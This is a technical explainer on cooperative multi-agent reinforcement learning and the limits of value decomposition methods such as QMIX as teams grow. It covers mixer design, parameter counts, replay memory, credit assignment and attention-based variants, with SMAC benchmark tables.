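# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with dozens of agents per team, and the limits of value decomposition methods such as QMIX

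## Shared rewards, joint actions and how QMIX works

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent is anything that picks its own actions, such as a robot, a traffic signal or a soldier in a computer game. At each time step the whole team receives a single number, the shared reward, with no breakdown of how much of it is due to each agent.

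QMIX is a widely used method for this setting. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced it in *QMIX* (2018) and extended the analysis and tests in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). QMIX learns to estimate the team's future reward by combining one score per agent, so that the agents can train together and then act separately. Researchers call this approach value decomposition and developed it mostly on teams of two to about ten agents, so it remains unclear how well its parts work with thirty agents or three hundred.

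### The cooperative problem

In an example warehouse, thirty robots carry shelves to a packing station. Each robot has five actions: four drive it north, south, east or west, and the fifth lifts or sets down a shelf. It sees only the floor within a few metres. The team as a whole earns one point whenever a shelf arrives at the station.

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by these parts:

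- $n$ agents (the robots);
- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the world (every robot's position and load, every waiting order);
- for each agent $i$ a set of actions $a_i$, which together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, one number for the whole team;
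- for each agent a set of observations $o_i$, with a probability of seeing them given the joint action and the new state;
- a horizon (the number of steps before the task ends) or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An agent often needs more than its latest observation to choose well. For example, a robot that passed a blocked aisle two steps ago should remember it. Each agent therefore acts on its history $h_i$, the record of what it has seen and done. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. A solution is a set of policies $\pi_i$, one per agent, each mapping a history $h_i$ to an action $a_i$. The best set maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$.

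Finding the exact best set of policies is feasible only for tiny problems. For a single decision-maker who sees the whole state, the computation grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, the problem is NEXP-complete, which in practice means roughly doubly exponential growth. Practical methods therefore learn approximate solutions from experience.

One difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions, six have 15,625, and thirty have $5^{30}$, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$. A learner that kept a separate value for each joint action would need that many values for every possible state of the warehouse.

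### Between independent and central learning

The simplest way to avoid the growth in joint actions is to let every agent learn alone. In independent Q-learning, each robot learns a function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and the convergence guarantees of ordinary Q-learning no longer hold. Each robot also receives rewards for deliveries it had nothing to do with. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call these spurious rewards. They tested only pairs of agents, but expected the problem to get worse in larger teams, where most rewards are unrelated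 to any given agent.

The opposite choice is one central learner that treats the team as a single agent whose action is the whole joint action. It can in principle coordinate anything, but it has to choose among $9 \times 10^{20}$ joint actions and needs every robot's observations while the warehouse is running. Sunehag and colleagues found that central learning went wrong even with two agents. One learned a useful policy, while the other learned to do very little because its exploration interfered with the first agent and lowered the team's reward. They call this the lazy agent problem and compare it to a football team whose weaker striker learns to stop shooting.

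Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lies between these two. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato says that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and the label covers anything from independent learners that share a little information to a central policy that someone later tries to split into parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative tasks.

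Value decomposition is one branch of CTDE. The main alternatives are policy-gradient methods, which adjust each agent's action probabilities directly and use a second network, the critic, to estimate whether an outcome was better than expected. Two of them build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that estimates future reward from that agent's own observations. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that IPPO matched or beat methods with a joint value function on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of StarCraft II combat scenarios in which each unit is one agent.

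Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a critic that has information about the whole team during training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that such PPO-based methods often matched or outperformed competing methods that learn from stored experience on four groups of test tasks.

### Adding agent values, then mixing them

A value-decomposition method learns a team value $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, an estimate of the team's discounted future reward for a joint action, where $\mathbf{h}$ stands for all the agents' histories. It computes this number from the agent values $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. In the value decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues the computation is a plain sum:

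$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The sum works well when the task nearly splits into separate jobs, such as when each robot serves its own aisle and rarely meets another. Only the total has to match the team's future reward. Because a single $Q_i$ need not forecast anything, several authors prefer to call it a utility.

After training, each robot takes the action with its own highest $Q_i$. Since a sum is largest when every term is largest, thirty separate choices add up to the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this property individual-global-max (IGM):

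$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \big( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) \big)$$

Under IGM, each agent's own best action is also its part of the best joint action. Without this property, the agent values would be of little use at execution, when no central computer is available to search the combinations of actions.

QMIX starts from the observation that a sum is more than IGM requires. It replaces the sum with a function $f$, the mixer, which may also depend on the state, and places one condition on it, the monotonic constraint:

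$$Q_{tot} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n; s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Raising any agent's value must never lower the team value, and this constraint is enough for IGM. If the robots start from any joint action and robot 1 switches to the action with its highest $Q_1$, one input to the mixer rises or stays the same and the others don't change, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot fall. The same is true when robot 2 switches, then robot 3, and so on to robot 30. The robots end at the same joint action wherever they started, so no joint action can have a higher team value than the one in which every robot takes its own highest-valued action. Finding it takes $30 \times 5 = 150$ comparisons instead of $9 \times 10^{20}$.

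A small game from the 2018 paper shows how the extra freedom helps. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In the first table, every joint action gives the team a reward of 7. In the second, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if exactly one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. The best plan is to pick the second table and have both agents choose B. No sum of two agent values can produce 0, 1, 1 and 8, because switching from A to B would have to add 1 when the teammate chooses A and 7 when the teammate chooses B. The closest sum, by least squares, gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN had learned a value of 6.51 for the joint action whose true reward is 8, so it chose the first table. QMIX learned 8.00 and chose the second.

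Son and colleagues stress that additivity and monotonicity are each sufficient for IGM but not necessary, so QMIX cannot represent some tasks that satisfy IGM. QMIX falls short when an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same time.

### One training step

QMIX trains on stored experience. The agents play whole episodes, in which each agent usually takes the action with the highest value by its own estimate and sometimes acts at random. The algorithm saves these episodes in a memory called the replay buffer. Each training step draws a batch of episodes from the buffer and works through them one time step at a time.

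QMIX begins with the agent networks. Each is a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step. It takes in the agent's current observation and last action, and outputs one value for each available action. For a robot in the warehouse, that means five values. The algorithm selects the value of the action the robot actually took, so thirty robots contribute thirty values.

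These thirty numbers go into the mixer, a small feed-forward network whose weights are all zero or positive. QMIX uses this restriction to enforce the monotonic constraint, because raising an input cannot lower the output when the weights are non-negative and the activation functions are increasing. The additive terms, or biases, can be positive or negative.

Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the global state as input and output the mixer's weights, so the weights change with the state. An absolute value makes them non-negative. Rashid and colleagues used hypernetworks because the team value must be free to rise or fall with the state. For example, more robots in one aisle could raise the team value early in a shift and lower it later. If the state were fed straight into the mixer alongside the agent values, the team value could move in only one direction as a state variable increased.

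In some actor-critic methods, training with information that no agent has at execution biases learning. QMIX's mixer also uses such information, in the form of the state, but Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this adds no bias of that kind. It is less clear how much the state helps. In the 2020 article, Rashid and colleagues removed the state from the mixing weights, and performance fell on three SMAC scenarios. Marchesini and colleagues tested on a lighter version of SMAC and on a box-pushing task, and found that replacing the state with constant or random vectors could work as well or better.

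With the team value in hand, the algorithm compares it to a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}', s'; \theta^-)$$

Here $r$ is the shared reward at that step, primes mark the next time step, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of all the network parameters, refreshed only occasionally to keep the target steady. Computing the maximum over joint actions directly would be infeasible, but IGM allows the algorithm to take each agent network's highest action value at the next step and pass those values through the mixer. Training minimises the squared temporal-difference error, $\delta = y - Q_{tot}$, summed over the batch.

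Finally, the algorithm works backwards from the error through the mixer into each agent network, adjusting all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After training, the mixer and hypernetworks are no longer needed, and each robot keeps only its agent network.

Most implementations use parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network instead of thirty different ones. The network's input includes an identification number so that two robots in the same position can still behave differently. Every robot's experience improves the same network, and the number of agent-network parameters hardly grows with the team. The practice is common well beyond QMIX. Amato counts IPPO as a CTDE method because its agents use one network during training, even though each critic is local.

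### Where credit assignment happens

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, describe it as a critical challenge for CTDE, because the algorithm has to deduce individual contributions from global rewards only. In QMIX no separate module does this work. It happens in the backward pass, and the chain rule shows where. With $\theta_i$ for the parameters of agent $i$'s network and the target held fixed, the update to $\theta_i$ is proportional to

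$$\delta \cdot \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The last factor only translates a desired change in $Q_i$ into changes in the network. The learning signal for agent $i$ is therefore the product of the first two factors, the team's error and the derivative of the team value with respect to $Q_i$. Liu and colleagues define an agent's credit as this derivative.

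Suppose a shelf arrives sooner than expected and the error is +3. In VDN every derivative equals 1, so all thirty robots receive +3, including one that sat at a charging point. QMIX can do better if the mixer has learned to weight the robots differently in that state. If the derivative is 0.8 for the robot carrying the shelf and 0.1 for the one charging, they receive 2.4 and 0.3.

Because the monotonic constraint rules out negative derivatives, every nonzero signal at a given time step has the same sign as the team's error. If the shelf arrived early even though a robot was blocking the aisle, the update still raises the value of blocking slightly, or at best leaves it unchanged.

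Neither method needs the credit at any one time step to be fair. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) interprets VDN as giving each agent credit according to how well its own observations and actions predict the team's return. The charging robot gets +3 at one time and a negative reward at another, and since nothing it sees or does predicts which, its values should settle near a constant. This takes data, and there is more variation to average out when more teammates' actions affect the reward.

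The mixer may add little discrimination to this in practice. Rashid and colleagues plotted trained mixers for the 2020 article and found them close to linear at nearly every time step in the two SMAC scenarios they examined. The derivatives of such a mixer hardly depend on the agent values, so each agent has a nearly fixed weight for a given state. A mixer with two linear layers and no nonlinearity recovered most of QMIX's advantage over a single linear layer, apparently because the extra layer makes the fit easier to learn.

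In a harsher test, Liu and colleagues shuffled the order in which the agent values entered the mixer at every training epoch, so that the mixer could not learn which input belonged to which agent. On two SMAC tasks, the shuffled version performed about as well as ordinary QMIX, and its credits had a similar distribution. The mixers in those tasks seem to have made little use of agent identity. That may be harmless where units are interchangeable, but the result gives little support to the idea that QMIX succeeds by identifying individual contributions. *QLLM* (2025) makes the related criticism that mixing networks are hard to interpret and slow to converge.

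### What the original papers claimed about team size

Both QMIX papers describe a factored representation that "scales well in the number of agents". This is true of choosing actions, since the number of comparisons grows linearly with the team. The claim does not cover the size of the mixer, which has one input per agent and weights computed from a description of the whole state. Nor does it mean that thirty agents will learn as reliably as five.

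In 2018, the evidence for QMIX came from StarCraft II teams of three to nine units. Rashid and colleagues left tasks with "a larger number and greater diversity of units" to future work, along with better-coordinated exploration for settings with many learning agents. The 2020 article introduced SMAC as a standard benchmark, with 14 scenarios and up to 27 agents, though 12 of the scenarios have ten agents or fewer. The article's open research problems include exploration, richer team values and the gap between value-based and policy-based methods, but not larger teams. A successor benchmark, *SMACv2* (2022), randomises unit types and starting positions. Newer systems such as *SACHI* (2026) still use QMIX as a component; *SACHI* feeds it agent values computed from richer, coordination-aware inputs.

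QMIX had the highest win rate across SMAC as a whole of the methods in the 2020 comparison. In one of the two large scenarios, however, 24 learning agents (20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings) fight an identical army, and independent Q-learning easily found a winning strategy. Every other method, including QMIX, struggled there, and their results varied widely from run to run.

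## How the mixing network grows with the team

As a team gets larger, choosing actions with QMIX still takes little computation. The computation needed for training grows faster, because the mixing network's weights depend on a description of the whole state, which gets longer with every agent.

### Choosing actions

QMIX saves even more comparisons with SMAC's largest team than with the thirty warehouse robots. On the map 27m_vs_30m, 27 Marines (basic infantry units) fight 30 enemy Marines. Each agent has 36 actions: one attack for each enemy, four moves, stopping, and a "no-op" for dead units. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024) gives the number of joint actions as about $10^{42}$, compared with about 300 actions in the board game Go. QMIX picks each agent's highest-valued action separately, so it needs only 27 × 36, or 972, comparisons.

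The agent network also grows slowly. All 27 Marines share one network, but its input has a segment for every other unit, so it grows with the number of units. The network that Rashid and colleagues used in 2018, with a 64-unit recurrent layer between two fully connected layers, has about 30,000 parameters when five Marines fight six and about 50,000 when 27 fight 30.

### Is a central learner really impractical?

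One argument for splitting the team value is that a central learner cannot cope with exponentially many joint actions. Rashid and colleagues wrote that a fully centralised critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, De Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025) noted that few researchers had tested this claim in a controlled setting. They compared a central PPO learner, which chooses the whole joint action, with independent PPO learners.

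De Kock and colleagues began with the Climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. The team's reward is 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other chooses the second. An agent that learns alone while its teammate is still exploring risks this penalty whenever it chooses the first action, so it settles for a safer action with a lower reward. They then built larger games of this kind, with two to seven agents and two to eight actions per agent. The largest had $8^7$, or 2,097,152, joint actions. They trained the agents for 1 million to 200 million steps.

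With enough training, the central learner found the best joint action, but the independent learners did not. The exception was needle in a haystack, a game designed to test exploration, where the independent learners explored about as well as the central learner.

Central learning did worse on more complex benchmarks. It kept up with independent learning on Level-Based Foraging, in which three or four players collected food. It learned much less efficiently than independent learning on warehouse tasks with two or four robots and on SMAX, a faster version of SMAC, with five units. It also needed far more memory on SMAX, which de Kock and colleagues attribute to the larger number of actions per unit. They conclude that central controllers are effective only in small-scale settings.

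The number of joint actions doesn't fully explain these results. In SMAC, five Marines facing six enemies have 12 actions each, which makes $12^5$, or 248,832, joint actions, about an eighth as many as in the largest of the simple games. But in the simple games the agents make a single decision and have nothing to observe, while a StarCraft team has to learn what to do in many situations.

Memory is a more direct obstacle. A central network with one output per joint action and 64 units in its last hidden layer would need about 16 million weights in its output layer alone for the five Marines, and more than $10^{43}$ for 27. The study therefore supports dividing up the choice of actions. It did not test value decomposition, so it is not evidence of how well QMIX's way of dividing the problem works in large teams.

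### How long the state gets

In SMAC, the state is a flat vector with a segment for each unit, so its length depends on how many units are on the map (*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The vector contains features of the allied and enemy units and the last action of every agent (*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

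An allied Marine takes four numbers, for its health, weapon cooldown and two coordinates. An enemy Marine takes three, because the state leaves out its cooldown. A last action takes one number for every action available, all zeros except for a one at the action taken. With $N$ agents and $M$ enemies, each agent has $M + 6$ actions, so the length of the state is

$$S = 4N + 3M + N(M + 6)$$

For five Marines against six, this gives a length of 98, as listed in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For 27 against 30, it gives 108 + 90 + 972 = 1,170, which agrees with *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The state is twelve times as long for a team about five times as large, and most of its length comes from the record of last actions.

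The formula needs extra terms for some maps. SMAC includes unit types in the state only when a team has more than one type (*SMAClite*, 2023). This is one reason the map MMM2, with ten agents of mixed types, has a state length of 322.

If the enemy army grows along with the team, the product $NM$ makes the state grow quadratically. In the warehouse, the state grows only linearly. Each robot has five actions regardless of team size, so its position, load and last action always take the same number of entries.

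When an environment provides no state, it is common to concatenate all the agents' observations instead, according to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). On 27m_vs_30m, each of the 27 agents has an observation of 285 numbers, so the concatenated state would have 7,695, more than six times as many as the state SMAC provides.

### Counting the mixer's parameters

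The mixer is small, with one hidden layer of width $E$, usually 32. With 27 agents, it needs 27 × 32 = 864 weights and 32 biases in the first layer, and 32 weights and one bias in the second, for a total of 929 numbers. All the trainable parameters are in the hypernetworks that produce these numbers.

A fully connected layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs has $ab$ weights and $b$ biases. In the layout shown in OpenDILab's *Source code for ding.model.template.qmix*, there are four hypernetworks. The two that produce weights have a hidden layer of width $H$, which is 64 by default. Their sizes are:

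- first-layer weights: $SH + H + HNE + NE$
- second-layer weights: $SH + H + HE + E$
- first-layer biases: $SE + E$
- final bias: $SE + 2E + 1$

With $E = 32$ and $H = 64$, the total is

$$P = 192S + 2080N + 2305$$

The formula gives 18,816 + 10,400 + 2,305 = 31,521 for 5m_vs_6m and 61,824 + 20,800 + 2,305 = 84,929 for MMM2. Both totals exactly match the sizes published in *Automatic Grouping for Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, He and colleagues, 2023). For 27m_vs_30m, the formula gives 224,640 + 56,160 + 2,305 = 283,105, which is nine times the total for 5m_vs_6m. About four-fifths of the 27m_vs_30m total comes from the length of the state.

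The growth is much faster in the original 2018 design, where the hypernetworks that produce the weights have a single linear layer. Every entry in the state then connects directly to every one of the $NE$ first-layer weights, and the total becomes

$$P_{\text{one-layer}} = SNE + NE + 3SE + 4E + 1$$

This gives 25,377 parameters for five Marines and 1,124,193 for 27, about 44 times as many. The increase comes from the $SNE$ term, which multiplies the length of the state by the number of agents. Since the state also gets longer with $N$, this term grows at least quadratically, and cubically in SMAC if the two armies grow together.

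In the two-layer design, the hidden layer sits between the state and the weights, so the terms for state length and team size add instead of multiplying. The parameter count is then linear in $N$ if the state grows linearly, and quadratic if the state grows quadratically. With 100 Marines on each side, the state would have 11,300 entries. The two-layer design would need about 2.4 million parameters, compared with about 37 million for the one-layer design.

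Zang and colleagues compared the mixers of five methods. QPLEX uses attention to learn how much weight to give each agent, and it loosens the monotonic constraint. ROMA gives agents learned roles. RIIT is an actor-critic method whose critic is a monotonic mixer, introduced by Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. GoMARL, Zang and colleagues' own method, learns how to group the agents.

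| Map | Agents | State length | QMIX | QPLEX | ROMA | RIIT | GoMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 68 | 21,601 | 72,482 | 13,281 | 37,986 | 26,530 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 98 | 31,521 | 107,574 | 25,377 | 51,362 | 31,554 |
| corridor | 6 | 282 | 68,929 | 303,808 | 81,537 | 122,882 | 53,859 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 179 | 53,313 | 197,460 | 63,393 | 93,986 | 51,427 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 230 | 63,105 | 243,156 | 81,345 | 118,466 | 61,028 |
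| MMM2 | 10 | 322 | 84,929 | 342,248 | 134,401 | 177,282 | 74,244 |

The two formulas reproduce the QMIX and ROMA columns on all six maps, which suggests that ROMA kept the one-layer design. The mixer's size depends on the length of the state as well as the number of agents. QMIX's mixer is larger on corridor, which has six agents, than on 8m_vs_9m, which has eight, because corridor has 24 enemies and so a longer state. GoMARL's mixer is smaller than QMIX's on the maps with six or more agents, mainly because only one of its hypernetworks takes the full state as input.

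### Memory for stored experience

The mixer's parameters take up little memory. Even 1.1 million of them fit in about 4.5 megabytes at four bytes each. The replay buffer is far larger, because it stores the state and every agent's observation at every time step.

On 27m_vs_30m that comes to 1,170 + 27 × 285 = 8,865 numbers per step. d4marl's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists a limit of 180 steps per episode for this map and 70 for 5m_vs_6m. Rashid and colleagues kept the latest 5,000 episodes in the buffer. If it reserves space for full-length episodes, it needs about 32 gigabytes for the 27 Marines and about half a gigabyte for the five in 5m_vs_6m. A server can hold 32 gigabytes, but many graphics cards can't. An experiment with 495 agents, covered under "Training on local information only", did run out of memory.

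A smaller replay buffer may not hurt. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX learned more stably with 5,000 stored episodes than with 20,000. They attribute this partly to experience going out of date faster when several agents are changing their behaviour at once.

### Larger mixers often do no better

Several methods that loosen QMIX's monotonic constraint have better published results than QMIX, but they often used larger networks and different training settings. On the map 6h_vs_8z, QMIX's mixer had about 41,000 parameters and QPLEX's had 476,000. LICA, a policy-gradient method with no monotonic constraint, had a critic with 29.7 million parameters.

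Hu and colleagues cut QPLEX's mixer to 152,000 parameters and LICA's critic to 389,000. They tuned every method's training settings in the same way, then retested the methods on nine hard SMAC maps and a predator-prey task. QMIX had the highest average score, at 94.9%. QPLEX scored 92.5% and LICA 29.2%. VDN, which has no mixer parameters, scored 91.2%.

The results on 27m_vs_30m are the most relevant to large teams. QMIX won 56% of the time there before Hu and colleagues improved its training settings, which included a different optimiser and learning targets based on more future steps. It then won 100% of the time with a mixer of the same size. VDN and QPLEX also reached 100%. The earlier failures with 27 agents therefore had more to do with training settings than with the size of the mixer.

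Size may still matter. Hu and colleagues matched sizes only to the same order of magnitude and changed several other settings at the same time. They shrank LICA's critic by a factor of 76, which may have contributed to LICA's low score. In a separate test on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, they widened QMIX's layers from 64 to 256 units and reported an 18% increase in win rate. Widening the agents' recurrent layer helped more than widening the mixer.

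SMAC may also be an easy case for a simple mixer. Hu and colleagues point out that its reward comes mostly from damage to enemy units, which divides easily into a sum of individual contributions. A task in which agents depend on each other more closely could need a more expressive mixer, and a team of 27 agents could then be harder to handle.

### The bottleneck hypothesis

Each agent may also learn too little from the team's error. QMIX and VDN both use flat decomposition, in which the mixer takes every agent's value directly, with no groups in between. Zang and colleagues argue that this becomes a bottleneck because it is hard to give each agent a sufficiently informative training signal. They credit this argument to Phan and colleagues, whose method, VAST, mixes the values of sub-teams instead.

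Each time step produces only one team error, whether the team has five agents or 300. Any difference between the agents' learning signals at that step must come from the mixer's derivatives, which the mixer learns from the same team errors. The state contains enough information to distinguish the agents' contributions, but Zang and colleagues argue that useful guidance is hard to extract from it.

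Poor results in a large team could also come from a mixer that is too small or from too little training data. The three explanations predict different things:

- If the mixer is too small, its estimate of the team value should stay inaccurate even with plenty of data, and a wider mixer should fix the problem.
- If there is too little data, the same network should catch up when it trains for longer.
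- If flat decomposition is the bottleneck, the team value could be accurate while individual agents still rank their own actions badly. A wider mixer would help little, but a mixer with groups and the same number of parameters would do better.

The last two are hard to separate, because more data can also average out a weak signal. It would help to know whether flat decomposition levels off below a grouped method or just takes longer to match it.

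For a more direct test, researchers could return the simulator to a saved situation, change one agent's action, and measure the average change in the team's future reward. They could then check whether that agent's values rank its actions in the same order as the measured changes. If the hypothesis is right, the two rankings should agree less as the team grows from five agents to 50, even when the team value remains equally accurate. Comparing sensible groups with randomly chosen ones would show whether the choice of groups matters or whether any smaller set of inputs to the mixer would help.

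In tests by Zang and colleagues, GoMARL learned better than a well-tuned QMIX on four of the six maps in the table and about as well on the other two. On three of those four, GoMARL's mixer was about the same size as QMIX's or smaller, so a shortage of mixer capacity is an unlikely explanation for QMIX's lower results on those three. But GoMARL also changes the agent networks, so the improvement may not come from the grouped mixer alone. The largest team in these tests had ten agents, well below the team sizes at which the bottleneck should matter most.

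## Networks that accept any number of teammates

A standard QMIX network works for only one team size. If a warehouse adds one robot to a trained team of thirty, the mixer has no input for the new robot's value and the hypernetworks cannot take in the longer state, so the whole team has to train again. Several newer designs avoid this by treating agents and the objects around them as items in a set, which can have any number of members.

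### Where QMIX fixes the team size

Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to three parts of QMIX that depend on the number of units:

- the agent network's input, which has a segment for every other unit;
- the hypernetworks' input, which is the whole state;
- the hypernetworks' output, which includes a row of mixing weights for each agent.

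Iqbal and colleagues replace the flat state with a set of equal-length vectors, one for each entity (any agent or object that matters to the task). A mask, which is a table of zeros and ones, records which entities each agent can see. The agents' actions need a separate fix because SMAC has one attack action per enemy. Each enemy gets a tag at the start of an episode, and the agent network has one attack action for every possible tag, so the number of enemies can vary up to a maximum that the designers choose in advance.

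### One attention layer

A network that reads a set has to turn any number of vectors into an output of fixed length. The simplest way is to average them, but then a robot blocking the aisle counts no more than an idle one at the far wall. An attention layer computes a weighted average instead and learns how to set the weights. It has three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of size $d \times h$, where $d$ is the length of an entity's vector $x_j$. For agent $i$ it works as follows:

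1. It computes a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, which represents the kind of information that is useful to agent $i$.
2. For every entity $j$ it computes a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, which represents the kind of information that entity $j$ offers, and a content vector, $v_j = x_j W_V$. The usual name for $v_j$ is "value", but it has nothing to do with agent values.
3. It scores each entity by how well its key matches the query: $e_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{h}$. Entities that agent $i$ cannot see get a score of $-\infty$.
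4. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with a function called softmax: $w_{ij} = \exp(e_{ij}) / \sum_m \exp(e_{im})$.
5. It adds up the weighted content: $z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$.

Suppose a robot sees itself, a loaded robot and an empty shelf, and their scores are 0, 2 and 1. The weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the output mostly describes the loaded robot. A robot out of sight has a weight of exactly zero. The output has $h$ numbers whether the robot sees three entities or three hundred, and the order of the entities does not affect it.

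The three matrices have $3dh$ weights in total, whatever the size of the team, but the amount of computation grows with the team. With $N$ agents and $M$ other entities, the layer computes $N(N+M)$ scores. Counting only the scores between robots, a team of thirty needs 900 and a team of three hundred needs 90,000. This quadratic growth mainly affects training. After training, each robot computes only its own row of scores, so its work grows linearly with the number of entities it sees.

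Agents that act separately can use only one such layer, because with two layers, robot 1 could learn about robot 3 through robot 2's output even if robot 1 cannot see robot 3.

### Attention QMIX and REFIL

Attention QMIX uses these layers in both the agent network and the hypernetworks of QMIX. In the agent network, an attention layer summarises the visible entities before the recurrent layer. In the hypernetworks, every agent supplies a query, and the layer uses no mask because these networks run only during training. The layer outputs one row per agent, so the stacked rows form a weight matrix whose height matches the number of agents. The remaining mixer parameters come from averages over the rows.

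The hypernetworks keep the mixer monotonic by applying a softmax across the hidden units, which Iqbal and colleagues found more stable than QMIX's absolute value. The softmax makes each agent's first-layer weights add up to 1, so the mixer can give one agent more influence than another only by sending its value to different hidden units.

Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Imagined Learning (REFIL) adds a second training task. At the start of each episode it draws a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 and puts each entity in group one with probability $p$, otherwise in group two. Each agent network then computes two extra values, one from the visible entities in the agent's own group and one from those in the other group. The mixer combines these $2n$ values into a second estimate of the team value, $Q_{aux}$, and training compares both estimates with the same target:

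$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_Q + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

A robot meeting one other robot in a narrow aisle faces much the same problem whether the building holds two robots or thirty. Random splits sometimes isolate such a pair, which trains the network to ignore the other robots. The splits stop after training, and each agent acts on its own observations.

Iqbal and colleagues tested REFIL on StarCraft battles in which each side had three to eight units and the number changed between episodes. It consistently beat attention QMIX, and a version that averaged the entities without attention did poorly. The extra task helped when its weight was $\lambda = 0.5$, but with $\lambda = 1$ the agents learned almost nothing. REFIL took about 24 hours to run ten million steps, compared with 16 for attention QMIX.

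In a simpler game, eight agents had to gather with the other members of their assigned group. Splitting the agents by their true groups worked only slightly better than attention QMIX, while splitting them randomly clearly outperformed it. The benefit seems to come more from variety in the splits than from finding the right groups. All these tests used the same range of team sizes in training and testing, so they do not show how the methods perform on teams larger than those in training.

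### A coach for changing teams

Some tasks require an agent to know about teammates it cannot see. For example, if only the most skilled agent present should do a job and team members come and go, an agent with a narrow view cannot tell whether it is the most skilled. *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a coach that sees the whole state. Every few steps, the coach sends each agent its own short vector, called a strategy, and the agent's network uses the latest one as an additional input.

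The method, COPA, is built on attention QMIX and keeps its monotonic mixer. An extra training objective rewards strategies that an observer could work out from the agent's later behaviour, which discourages agents from ignoring the coach. To save messages, the coach can send a new strategy only when it differs from the old one by at least a threshold $\beta$. The resulting loss in team value is at most

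$$\frac{2(n\,\eta\,\beta + \kappa)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\eta$ measures how sensitive the team value is to a change in strategy and $\kappa$ is the error in the learned team value. The first term grows with the number of agents $n$, so a team ten times as large needs a threshold a tenth as high for the same guarantee.

Liu and colleagues trained agents in teams of two to four to collect resources and catch an invader, then tested them without further training in larger and changing teams. The table gives the average reward per episode. "Messages" is the share of time steps at which an agent receives information from outside its own view.

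| Method | 5 agents | 6 agents | 2–6 agents, changing | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFIL | 90.5 | 109.3 | 61.5 | none |
| Attention QMIX | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 | none |
| Hand-written greedy rule | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 | – |
| Attention QMIX with a full view | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 | 100% |
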